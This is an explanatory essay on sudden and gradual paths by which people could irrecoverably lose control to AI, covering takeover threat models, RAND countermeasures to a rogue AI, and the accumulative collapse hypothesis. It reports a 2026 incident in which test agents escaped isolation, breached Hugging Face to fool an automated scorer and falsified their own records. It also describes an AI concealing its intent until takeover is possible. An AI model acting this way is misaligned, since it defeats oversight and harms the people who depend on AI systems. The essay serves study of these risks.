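# Sudden and gradual ways of losing control to AI, and whether gradual loss has a point of no return

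## What does it mean to lose control irrecoverably?

Losing control to artificial intelligence (AI) would mean that people could no longer decide what happens to them. Writers on the subject distinguish two ways this could happen. AI systems might act against human decisions, or they might make so many of the decisions that human ones have little effect.

In the decisive pathway, people lose control to AI in one abrupt, large-scale event and cannot regain it. One example is a takeover by a system that disables everyone able to stop it.

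The accumulative pathway can take years to reach the same outcome, through many smaller harms or dependencies, none of which would be enough alone. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes one version of it, the accumulative hypothesis.

Unlike a sudden loss of control, a gradual one may have no clear date, and people living through it would want to know how long they still have to reverse it. Whether they could find out depends largely on what "control" and "irrecoverable" mean, and the literature uses both terms somewhat loosely.

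### What a whole society controls

Most writing on the subject treats control as something people have over a machine. For example, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly set up, describes loss of control as people having no dependable way to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down.

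*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) instead defines control by what people can do. By its definition, people are in control if they can set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where the goals are not things that would have happened anyway. So nobody controls the sunrise, because it comes whatever anyone does, or a lottery win (short of cheating), because luck is not reliable.

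A person, firm or state needs four things to be in control in this sense. It must be able to set goals and change them later. It needs a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening. It needs a wide enough range of responses to deal with whatever gets in its way, which cybernetics calls requisite variety. And its parts must work towards its goals rather than their own. It can lose any of these without a machine gaining control of anything. For example, a court swamped with AI-generated fake evidence loses some control over its own work.

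Control is harder to define for humanity as a whole, which has no central authority or written objectives. Its goals emerge from billions of people arguing, trading and imitating one another. Chin and colleagues therefore treat control at this scale as a collective capacity to set and change the goals that determine humanity's future. Their example is the response to ozone depletion. People detected that the ozone layer was thinning, agreed to ban the chemicals responsible and carried out the ban, and the layer has gradually been recovering.

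A society could be very good at achieving its existing goals but unable to reset them, and it might not find this out until it wanted to change them.

One objection is that humanity cannot lose control because it never had it. Some social theorists go further and hold that outsiders can only nudge a social system, not command it. Chin and colleagues reply that reliably nudging a system towards a desired result is already a kind of control, if an imperfect one. That seems right for present purposes, because a world that can organise a ban on ozone-destroying chemicals differs from one that cannot, even if one doesn't call the difference control.

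But the definition is so broad that a person who misses a train, a government that loses an election and a society that suffers an epidemic have all lost some control. Chin and colleagues accept this, and care about whether a failure dies down or grows, an idea they borrow from the mathematics of stability, and whether the people affected can recover. So the outcome to fear is a permanent loss of control, which the definition does not single out by itself.

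In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales distinguishes more finely between the things people might lose. Domination means that AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means that people lose the power to build a good life, with food, shelter, company and something worth doing. Disenfranchisement means that humanity loses its influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Humanity is not disenfranchised in this sense under a human dictator, however miserable people are, because a human still makes those decisions.

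Bales also points out that having power over someone doesn't necessarily disempower them. A decent basketball coach, for example, chooses the line-up and the training with the players' consent, and the players are better off for it. Bales writes about takeover, where AI systems actively seize power, and concludes that the most radical forms of disempowerment would require extremely strong AI empowerment, for which the case remains speculative. But the categories apply equally well to slow change. Disenfranchisement comes closest to losing the collective capacity to reset goals, and it can happen even when everyone is well fed.

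### The two-part test

Delegation means handing AI the tasks or decisions that people would otherwise carry out themselves. There is plenty of it already, and most of it looks reversible. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, give a test for when it has gone too far. Surviving people are permanently disempowered only if two things hold:

- they have lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction
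- realistic means of restoring that influence are permanently absent.

Dependence alone does not meet the test, and neither does temporary delegation or an interruption of control that ends.

Suppose a country lets AI run its power grid because no human crew could balance the load as well. If it keeps trained operators, manual controls and a law that lets a minister order a return to human operation, it depends heavily on AI but has lost very little control. Now suppose the operators retire, nobody replaces them, and a contractor scraps the manual controls. The country is losing its means of taking back control, even though the AI still does exactly what ministers ask. The two halves of the test can therefore be met in either order, since a society may lose its influence but keep the means of regaining it for some years, or let those means decay while the systems still follow instructions.

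Sienicki and Sienicki attach a quantity to each side of this. The first, H(t), runs from 0 to 1 and stands for how much effective influence people have at time t. The second is a probability:

Q = P(not E | F)

Here F is a hazardous process, which may be gradual, and E is the permanent loss of meaningful human agency. Q is the chance that people keep or regain their agency, given that F is under way, and H is how much influence they have now. The combination to worry about is high H with low Q, because everything would look fine even though people would probably end up with no influence for good.

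Neither Q nor H can show that the endpoint has been reached. Q is a forecast, and Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that H has no calibrated scale. H also has an important omission, since it doesn't specify how influence is spread among people.

Recoverability is how likely people would be to restore control *if they tried*, given the means they have at that time. It differs slightly from Q, which also depends on whether they try. A society that has every means of taking control back but no inclination to use them has high recoverability and low Q.

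Permanence is hard to prove. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that a civilisation's failure to recover from collapse by a particular date does not make the collapse irreversible, and the same must hold for disempowerment. They want evidence about why restoration would remain unavailable. That is a fair standard for scholars but less useful to governments, because by the time such evidence is complete it may be too late to act on it.

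### Why prosperous people could be living in a catastrophe

Permanent disempowerment is one kind of existential catastrophe. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the term, which Bales quotes, covers extinction and other events that permanently and drastically destroy Earth-originating intelligent life's potential for desirable development. The philosopher Toby Ord likewise treats extinction as one of several threats to humanity's long-term future. Sienicki and Sienicki consider three endpoints, which can overlap: extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation and permanent disempowerment.

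The definition of existential catastrophe depends on lost potential, and deaths count only to the extent that they reduce it. A population could be healthy, rich and well entertained while living under AI-run institutions that pursue goals its grandparents approved. If most people later concluded that some of those goals were a mistake, they could vote, protest and write books about it, but nothing would ever change. They would have lost every improvement that required people to change their minds and act on it. By the same reasoning, a disaster that kills an enormous number of people but leaves the survivors able to rebuild may fall short of an existential catastrophe.

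Not everyone will agree that the comfortable world is a catastrophe, because calling it one requires a judgment about which kinds of influence matter, as Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge. Chin and colleagues describe "AI successionists" who are open to digital species replacing humanity. Someone with that view could think the same world's potential is intact, and evidence about dependence would not settle the disagreement.

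Whatever one's view of it, the comfortable world makes a difference to the arithmetic of risk. Let C be a civilisation-scale catastrophe caused with the help of AI, let E now stand for any of the three endpoints, and let Q_cat be the chance of avoiding all three given C. The total probability of an existential outcome is then

P(E) = P(C) × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E and not C)

The first term covers disasters from which people do not recover. The second covers existential outcomes without any such disaster, which can include gradual disempowerment. Anyone who estimates the risk using only the probabilities of disaster and recovery has set the second term to zero, perhaps without meaning to.

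### Sudden and gradual loss in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines loss of control scenarios as ones where general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". This is the nearest thing to an official description. The report is a synthesis of research prepared with guidance from over 100 experts, some nominated by governments.

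Regaining control may be very costly or it may be impossible, and *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) bases its framework for responding to incidents on this distinction. It notes that cases where control cannot be regained need not end in extinction. They could range from dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely. The distinction is useful because people might decide against trying to regain control if the cost is high, but if regaining it is impossible, trying would not work. Only the impossible cases are strictly irrecoverable, although a society that always judges the cost too high will end up in much the same situation.

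Bengio and colleagues say nothing about speed except that it varies between scenarios. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), mentioned sudden "decisive" and gradual "accumulative" scenarios, and warned that the field had no standard terminology. The 2026 edition distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In active loss of control, AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and the report's section on loss of control covers only this kind. In passive loss of control, broad adoption of AI undermines human control because people rely on it too much for decisions and other important functions.

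Bengio and colleagues address passive loss in a footnote there and partly in a later section on human autonomy. In that section, they raise the possibility that disruptions to individual autonomy could accumulate across economic, political and social systems and eventually cross thresholds, affecting society at large. They call this highly speculative and add that researchers lack methods to detect or measure such aggregate effects.

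Whether loss of control is "active" or "passive" does not determine whether it is sudden or gradual. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) rightly lists speed as a separate dimension, since a system could actively undermine its overseers over many years. The same paper describes accumulative loss as a build-up of threats and vulnerabilities until a "trigger point", at which control is lost. This definition makes the trigger, the threshold and the loss simultaneous, but there is no reason to assume that they are, though they might be.

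### Four things people call "the moment"

"The moment of losing control" can mean any of four things. The *visible disaster* is the harm everybody can see. The *trigger* is the event that sets off a collapse in an already weak system. A *threshold* is a value of some gradually changing quantity at which a system's long-run outcome changes abruptly. The *point of no return* is the time after which no available action has a realistic chance of restoring control.

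A man is asleep in a rowing boat above a waterfall. Until two o'clock the boat circles in an eddy behind a spit of land, where it could stay all afternoon. Then it drifts past the end of the spit into the main current. This is the threshold, because beyond it a boat left to itself will go over the falls. The current here is only half a metre per second, and crossing into it doesn't wake the man.

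The current picks up steadily as he drifts. Until 2:20 he could still wake and row back to the eddy. He passes the point of no return at 2:20, while still dry and comfortable, because the current has reached one and a half metres per second, which is as fast as he can row, and the banks are sheer rock, so he cannot land. The trigger comes at 2:23, when an oar catches on a rock and snaps, and the boat swings broadside and begins to fill. At 2:25 the boat goes over, in full view of the people on the bridge.

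The man would have gone over even with two sound oars, so an inquest that blamed the oar would be wrong. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo has similarly argued that the date of an AI takeover matters less than the earlier date at which people lose the ability to prevent it.

If the oar snaps at 2:10 instead, the man's chance ends immediately, because the current is at one metre per second and he can manage perhaps 0.7 with one oar. The trigger and the point of no return coincide, ten minutes before his chance would otherwise have run out. He would have had more time with an outboard motor and less with tired arms. The point of no return therefore depends on the means of rescue as much as on the river. For a society, those means include trained staff, working alternatives, legal authority and the ability to agree on using them. If they decay, society can reach the point of no return in a year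 when AI systems have not improved.

The boat comparison is misleading in two ways. A boat that passes its point of no return is certain to meet a visible disaster at the waterfall, but a society undergoing gradual disempowerment could pass its own while staying rich and never see a disaster. Visible trouble can also occur without a point of no return. In the summer of 2026, AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident was halted and nobody lost control irrecoverably, though the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that stopping it does not ensure that people can reliably control more capable agents.

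The rower also differs from a society in that he has one top speed, so his prospects go from good to hopeless at a single spot on the river. A society has many uncertain means of recovery, so its chance of recovering might slide from 90% to 50% to 5% without a sudden drop. Somebody then has to decide what counts as a "realistic" chance. A cut-off of one in twenty puts the point of no return earlier than a cut-off of one in a thousand, possibly by years.

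## How could control be lost in one abrupt event?

AI could take control in a single event only if some system, or a group of systems acting together, could defeat everyone who might resist. Bostrom calls this position a decisive strategic advantage. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* defines it as enough superiority to achieve complete world domination, and notes that how much is enough depends on the situation. A technology sufficient to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today. Domination may also be much harder to achieve than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from later attacks as well as present ones. For example, a country with a few hundred nuclear missiles can devastate its enemies without being able to rule them.

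According to *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024), the usual argument for why an AI would want to dominate people rests on two theses. The orthogonality thesis is that a system can combine any level of intelligence with any final goal, so a very intelligent one need not share people's goals. The instrumental convergence thesis is that most goals are easier to achieve with more resources and with nobody able to switch the system off. A system with no ill will could therefore have reason to take what people own and remove their means of stopping it, and a decisive strategic advantage would let it do both.

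Countries have not always used such advantages. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949, and it did not take over the world. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover* reports Bostrom's reply that many of the things that hold people back would not stop an AI. For example, few people would stake everything they own on a 50-50 chance of doubling it. An AI that valued each extra unit of resources as much as the last would take such a bet whenever the odds were better than even. Nobody knows whether training would produce an AI with goals like that.

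### How one system could reach everything

Kasirzadeh treats the world as a network of connected subsystems, such as financial markets, supply chains and communications. On this analysis, the decisive pathway depends on three assumptions:

- The disturbance has a single source, a superintelligent system with the wrong goals.
- That system has connections to so much infrastructure that its effects quickly reach every important subsystem.
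- Dependence runs mostly one way, so the rest of the world cannot push back and each effect reinforces the next.

Kasirzadeh illustrates self-reinforcing feedback loops with Bostrom's thought experiment about a superintelligent system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It starts by acquiring computing power, which helps it work out how to acquire more. Its influence spreads through the economy to factories and energy grids, and when people resist, its responses affect social and political life too. Each round makes it stronger and leaves outsiders with fewer ways to intervene. Nothing limits its growth the way hunger limits predators, whose numbers fall when they eat too much of their prey.

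The third assumption is the weakest, because at present AI and people depend on each other. Data centres need electricity and spare parts, which people supply. Astral Codex Ten's *How Could AI Kill All Humans?* raises the objection that if an AI killed everyone at once with a biological weapon, the power plants would stop and so would the AI. Self-replicating molecular machines might give the AI its own industry, but they may be physically impossible. Otherwise, an AI that wanted to outlast people would first need an economy that could run without them.

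### Why a disaster might be permanent

Humanity might recover from even a very deadly attack, because people live all over the world in very different circumstances. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore ask for an explanation of why nobody could stop a hazardous process and why nobody could recover from it afterwards. They describe a chain of six transitions, which starts with the hazardous process and passes through failed intervention, catastrophe and failed recovery, and ask for a separate argument for each. If each transition had an 80% chance of happening, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have about a 26% chance.

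But unlike the cause of most disasters, a hostile AI might still be there after a takeover. If it had survived the first attempt to stop it, it could oppose every later attempt, so the last transition might be close to certain once the others had happened. The AI's continued opposition, more than the amount of damage, would make the loss permanent.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines three last resorts that people might use to defeat a rogue AI. It assumes that the AI threatens catastrophe and has spread around the world, or soon will. It considers only measures with global reach that the United States could conceivably take alone and at short notice.

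One option is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages the electronics the AI runs on. Each explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150 of them. The walls of a data centre might still protect the machines inside, and nobody could find out without trying it. The explosions would also look exactly like a first strike to other nuclear powers. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

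Shutting down the internet could stop the AI from spreading further and its copies from coordinating. The easier way might be through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers that computers use. Twelve organisations run its root servers, and nine of them are headquartered in the United States. However, many other machines keep copies of the records, so most lookups would keep working for about a day, and a capable AI could probably use the numbers directly. Vermeer considers it impossible to cut the physical connections in any reasonable time, because that would mean dealing with over 1,000 exchange points and hundreds of undersea cables, along with satellites and private networks. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would still have to organise its removal without the internet.

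The remaining option is to fight AI with AI. People could release self-copying programs, or "digital vermin", to use up the computing power that the rogue AI needs, or they could send a "hunter/killer" AI to remove it. The hunter could have whole data centres to run on, while the rogue AI would have to find machines wherever it could. But the hunter would need enough independence to beat an unconstrained opponent while staying under human control, and Vermeer suspects that these requirements may be incompatible. This option is highly speculative, though it still looks more likely to work than the others.

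The study found no option that people could rely on. It is preliminary, though, and deliberately leaves out local measures such as cutting the power to a data centre, which Vermeer thinks would probably be better where people can identify specific targets. Its pessimistic conclusion therefore applies to a late stage. People would have a far better chance of stopping an AI confined to one building than one running on a million machines, even if neither had done any harm yet.

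Countries that had planned together would have more options, according to Vermeer, but they would also have to know what was attacking them. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Working out who was responsible emerged as a key need. A hostile AI could gain time by making that difficult.

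### The quiet years before an attack

In the slowest version of the decisive pathway, the AI "just waits", as Astral Codex Ten puts it. It behaves like today's AI systems, so people deploy it everywhere. It takes over most jobs, armies replace soldiers with drones, and eventually robots outnumber people. By then it can attack however it likes, because the mines, trucks and factories that keep the data centres running no longer need human workers.

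This answers the objection about the power plants, but it also moves the point of no return earlier. People would see an abrupt attack, but they would have lost the ability to defeat it at some earlier stage of the automation. Kokotajlo argues in *The date of AI Takeover* that the point of no return could come years before the usual milestones of advanced AI, such as a sudden acceleration of economic growth.

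Concealment does not by itself reduce people's chances of regaining control. In the early years of this scenario, people could probably cancel the drone orders and shut the system down, but they see no reason to try. Their chances fall later, as they give up the means of resisting, and the AI only has to avoid alarming them until then. Control is therefore lost before the attack.

The scenario is partly gradual, since people come to depend on AI over years. It still belongs to the decisive pathway because a single opponent exploits that dependence to take control in one event. Without such an opponent, the same dependence would not lead to an attack.

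### What happened in July 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face is the closest thing to a real example of an abrupt loss of control. OpenAI was testing AI agents on cybersecurity tasks, some of which were accidentally impossible to solve. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They seem to have mainly wanted to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it.

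The agents had been in contact for more than two days before the attack began on 11 July. They also extensively researched how to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records that the investigators evaluated contained falsified steps, all on a small scale. So the agents did some hidden preparation, though they were trying to deceive an automated scorer rather than the people in charge.

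The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many ended then, so it is hard to credit human vigilance with stopping the attack. Agents also compromised some of OpenAI's own systems, which the investigation did not cover. Still, the loss of control was limited, and people recovered from it.

The incident shows that many separate agents can take up a common project that nobody gave them, so Kasirzadeh's "single source" could be many agents. The incident is weak evidence about irrecoverable cases, because the agents were not trying to prevent a recovery. Christiano and Wiblin (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, say it differed from an attempted takeover mainly in that the agents did not see people as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely.

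Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback who sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, thinks an incident like the one in July could be hard to recover from if it involved a much stronger model. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, suspects that many people do not believe this, and lists ways such an incident could end better. For example, the AI might get its reward and stop seeking more control, or people might notice the problem while they could still fix it. The July incident can't settle the disagreement because the agents never resisted in that way.

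### Would one AI have to outrun everyone else?

On 9 November 2026, Christiano began a lecture series in Toronto by saying that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover, he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that anyone who wanted to stop them, even the US president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. A takeover in this sense could happen slowly, but in the near term Christiano worries most about a fast one.

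He has no quantitative model behind the forecast and says that any number is a subjective opinion. If developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, he would put the chance of a takeover at about 50%. He hopes the real figure is much lower, but considers the risk exceptionally high even with realistic policies. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports that in September he gave a 4% chance of a catastrophic loss of control within one year and 15% within three. By November, his figure for the next year was closer to 10% than 1%. AI's performance on research tasks in mathematics and computer science, and evidence that it was speeding up Anthropic's own work, had changed his view of how fast AI could advance.

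These percentages are one person's judgments and changed a lot in two months, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The mechanism by which control could be lost matters more. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his concern about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train more capable successors.

The main reason to doubt an abrupt takeover is that one actor would have to get far ahead of everyone else, including developers with their own AI and governments with armies. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* argues that a lead of months could be enough for the first superintelligent system to deal with its potential rivals. That sounds too short if progress continues at its usual pace, but recursive self-improvement could speed it up. Christiano thinks ten years of progress could happen in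 one. If two developers were level and one reached that speed six months before the other, it would be ahead by four and a half years of progress at the usual pace when the other began to accelerate. The lead would be much smaller if the rival stole the model, which Christiano thinks quite possible.

The cybersecurity expert Zack Korman doubts that events would go so smoothly for the AI. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, a debate published by his opponent, Liron Shapira, Korman argues that harms short of extinction can give people a chance to stop the AI, with drone strikes if necessary. Shapira replies that he can't see anyone at the AI companies with a button to stop it. Korman's point is good against an AI that attacks early or clumsily, but weaker against one that waits, because that AI gives people no early failures to learn from.

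An AI that waits also doesn't need to act faster than people can respond, since they give it the factories and drones themselves. It would still have to deal with other AI systems, which might expose it or fight it. The agents of July 2026 cooperated readily, but they worked for the same company and faced the same scorer. Systems built by competing firms or hostile states might not cooperate. Even if rival systems restrained one another, people could lose control, because the rivals might decide matters among themselves.

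## How could small harms add up to a collapse?

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, AI systems cause many disruptions over a period of years, each too small to threaten civilisation by itself. Together they wear down society's resilience, its capacity to absorb a shock and return to working order. Eventually some event sets off a collapse from which people cannot recover. This could happen without any AI that could defeat everyone who resists.

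In a 2024 preprint later published in the journal *Philosophical Studies*, Kasirzadeh argues that the "social" or "ethical" harms of AI, such as disinformation, discrimination and lost jobs, could become existentially serious if enough of them build up. Climate change works in a similar way, since no single emission of greenhouse gas matters much but the total does. The paper responds to a split between people who study these harms and people who study existential risks, usually from superintelligence. Many writers treat the two subjects as separate. For example, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in 2023 that the concerns of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru were not "existentially serious".

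The decline need not be steady. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries along the way, so a few good years would not refute the hypothesis.

### From a software bug to a collapse

Kasirzadeh uses systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a system affect one another, to divide the process into four stages:

1. Something small goes wrong, such as a bug in one AI model.
2. The effects spread through a network to whatever depends on that model. One trading error can set off a chain of automated trades in much the same way.
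3. The effects compound. Other systems build on the model's wrong answers and add errors of their own, or the disturbance travels round a loop and comes back larger.
4. The whole system changes abruptly. Once it has reached a critical threshold, a small disturbance is enough, as when a glass under rising pressure suddenly shatters.

The feedback loops can involve people as well as software. For example, a government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with more surveillance. Each round weakens democratic institutions a little.

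The first three stages often happen without the fourth. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that spare parts, other suppliers and emergency procedures can stop or reverse a failure as it spreads. Mathematical models of linked networks show failures cascading from one to another, but applying them to a real power grid requires evidence about what depends on what. Kasirzadeh's distinctive claim is that earlier disruptions use up these protections, so each new one is more likely to make matters worse instead of dying away.

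### The perfect storm of 2040

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a thought experiment called "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. The thought experiment is set in 2040, when AI assistants help run most of daily life and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data.

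By then, personalized propaganda has made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and link them into networks, called botnets, which they use to attack power grids and communications. Small private laboratories use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. People can no longer easily tell whether a message from a friend is genuine. Democracies watch their citizens almost as closely as dictatorships do, and many people keep their opinions to themselves.

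In this scenario, automation has also eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. The United States and China lead rival blocs with separate technology and financial systems. AI systems subject some groups to unfair scrutiny, and nobody has to account for it.

Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents at once. Billions of people lose power, already unstable financial markets collapse, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people so divided that they obstruct attempts to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks, whose errors used to be minor, fail more seriously in the unusual conditions. Governments are too busy at home to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

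In this version of the accumulative pathway, the causes build up over years, but the collapse is sudden enough that survivors could date it to a single day. This makes the label "accumulative" slightly awkward. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists "decisive systemic risks" separately from accumulative ones such as mass unemployment, and a sudden cascade through a weakened world could plausibly go under either heading.

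The scenario also ends without AI in charge of anything, since the blackouts would presumably hit data centres too. People lose control only in the broad sense that humanity can no longer set and achieve goals.

In *Global polycrisis*, a study of how crises around the world become entangled, Lawrence, Homer-Dixon and colleagues (2024) object to the metaphor of a "perfect storm" because it suggests a run of bad luck. The name fits the 2040 scenario poorly for the same reason, since the troubles there make one another worse. Manipulation causes distrust, for instance, and distrust makes a blackout harder to manage.

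### How banks ran down their reserves

A society could lose most of its resilience without noticing. In *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh uses banking to explain how. According to the paper, decades of deregulation led banks to hold less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from the others, so the system still absorbed shocks, and there were no failures to prompt stricter rules. This worked until reserves fell below a certain level.

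If ten banks each hold $10 million in cash and one bank's customers withdraw $15 million in a day, that bank can borrow $5 million from the other nine and open as usual the next morning. If each bank held only $2 million, the bank would need to borrow $13 million, and the others would have $18 million between them. It would still open, so customers would see no difference even though the system had lost 80% of its reserves. But if each bank held $1 million, the others could lend only $9 million of the $14 million needed. The bank would fail, and if the others had lent it their cash, they would have none left for their own customers.

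A good record of surviving shocks is therefore weak evidence that a society would survive the next one. In the years before 2040, people could correctly point to a dozen cyberattacks that had ended within a week.

Shocks can also make a society stronger. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) examined 154 prehistoric population downturns in 16 regions, using radiocarbon dates from archaeological sites to estimate how populations rose and fell. Populations that had more frequent downturns tended to resist them better and recover from them better. This is evidence against any general rule that repeated harms wear societies down.

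It may not help much with AI, however. The typical downturn lasted about a century, which gave people generations to adapt. There may also be some survivorship bias, because a population that vanished in its first downturn could not have a second. People presumably learned from these downturns because they suffered in them, whereas the banks learned nothing because borrowing hid their shortages. If that is right, the most dangerous AI harms would be the ones that people keep covering with temporary fixes, because nobody would learn from them.

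### Would another trigger have done the same?

The cyberattack that Kasirzadeh calls "the tipping point" triggers the collapse, but it may not be the moment when people lost control. One test is whether the collapse would have happened without it. If a solar storm or a pandemic would have brought down the same world a year later, the attack mainly determined when the collapse happened.

The financial crisis of 2007–09 is a useful comparison. In *Some Reflections on the Crisis and the Policy Response* (2012), Ben Bernanke, who chaired the US Federal Reserve during the crisis, distinguishes the events that triggered it from the weaknesses that made it so severe. Losses on subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with poor credit) over the whole crisis were smaller than what the world's stock markets sometimes lose in a day, although many popular accounts blame these loans for the crisis.

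The fall in house prices was much larger and wiped out nearly $7 trillion of paper wealth. But the crash in dot-com shares a few years earlier had wiped out more than $8 trillion and led only to a short, mild recession, so the size of the shock cannot explain the difference.

Bernanke's explanation is that many kinds of investors shared the dot-com losses, while the housing losses fell heavily on a few important firms that had borrowed too much. A different shock to the same firms would therefore probably have caused a similar crisis in 2008, but a second dot-com crash might not have.

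The Pueblo societies of the US Southwest are a much older case. Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2021), in *Loss of resilience preceded transformations of pre-Hispanic Pueblo societies*, used tree rings to reconstruct yearly building activity and growing conditions for maize over eight centuries. They studied five sharp declines in building, most of which marked the end of an established way of life. Before four of them, the amount of building in one year depended increasingly on the amount the year before. This suggests that disturbances were taking longer to fade, a sign of falling resilience.

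Poor harvests accompanied some of these changes, but worse harvests had come earlier without causing a collapse, as one would expect if lost resilience mattered more than the trigger. The exception was the last collapse, in the late 1200s, when the climate turned sharply worse and the remaining farmers left the region. A large enough shock may cause a collapse even in a resilient society. The evidence is also indirect, since tree-felling is only a rough guide to how people felt about their society.

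Lawrence and colleagues argue that a crisis requires both slow stresses and a fast trigger. A smaller trigger is enough when the system is weaker. They add that the trigger can be the last increment of a stress that has been building for years.

The cyberattack of 2040 looks like such a last straw, because it follows years of increasingly sophisticated attacks. If defenders had stopped it, another would probably have followed, so the world of 2040 would have collapsed soon anyway. But Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile society, and this attack blacks out three continents at once, which would be a disaster even for a healthy society. The scenario would illustrate the hypothesis better if the final event were something that people had once coped with easily, such as a two-day power cut in one country.

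Even if another trigger would have caused the same collapse, people did not necessarily lose control when their resilience fell, because they might have restored it in time. Suppose that shocks arrive at random, and that retraining operators, rebuilding reserves and regaining public trust takes 20 years and gives no protection until it is finished. If a shock large enough to cause a collapse comes once a century on average, people have about an 82% chance of finishing first. If one comes every ten years, the chance is about 14%, and if one comes every four years, it is below 1%. Shocks large enough to cause a collapse can become more frequent even if shocks overall do not, because a fragile society can collapse under ones that it used to survive.

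If collapse is irreversible, the point of no return depends on whether people can finish repairs before the next large shock. If sufficiently large shocks came once a century, the point of no return would be the shock that caused the collapse, because people had good prospects until then. If they came every four years, people would have passed it earlier, when they became so fragile, even though nothing had collapsed yet. Repairs could also take longer as time goes on. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that AI becomes harder to get rid of as people deploy it more widely in the economy.

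### Why would nobody recover?

Kasirzadeh argues that a collapse in one region or sector could quickly affect everyone, because today's world is far more interconnected than any earlier civilisation. This is a reply to the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has always recovered. Kasirzadeh gives the example of COVID-19, which began in one region and disrupted economies and supply chains all over the world.

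This reply explains how a collapse could spread but not why it would last. COVID-19 is an awkward example, because the world economy recovered within a few years.

A stronger reply is that a global collapse might leave nobody able to help. The last Pueblo farmers of the region could move south. In 2008, central banks were still working and could rescue commercial banks. In the MISTER scenario, every government has its own emergency, and there is nowhere unaffected to go. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that safeguards that look separate can fail together if they rely on the same communications or sources of information. A society might still have its engineers and equipment but be unable to organise them.

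That could explain many terrible years, but permanent collapse is a much stronger claim. Wars end, and survivors would have books, tools and a good idea of what had gone wrong. No hostile AI would stop them from rebuilding. Grey and Segerie note that researchers have argued an irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

Permanence is easier to explain if the chaos ends in a new order that is stable and bad. Lawrence and colleagues observe that a crisis can end this way, and that slavery and imperialism caused immense suffering for long periods because they were so stable. The governments of 2040 might restore order with emergency powers and AI surveillance that nobody could later remove. Kasirzadeh's scenario stops before anything like this happens, so it better supports a weaker claim that Kasirzadeh also mentions, that small harms could add up to a catastrophe, permanent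 or not.

### Can anyone use the theory?

Another objection is that the accumulative model is too complex to be useful, because nobody could track how so many small disruptions interact. Kasirzadeh replies that this complexity is an advantage, because it reflects the real world and can help people decide what to monitor, whereas the story of the paperclip maximiser leaves most of that complexity out.

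The reply is only half convincing, because a realistic model can still be impossible to use, and this one has no numbers. Kasirzadeh leaves the value of any critical threshold to later work and suggests that researchers could look for it with risk assessments, historical precedents, expert opinion and regular monitoring. MISTER is a scenario, not a simulation, so it cannot show how likely a collapse is or how much manipulation or unemployment would cause one. Because the hypothesis also allows for temporary recoveries, it is hard to say what evidence would count against it.

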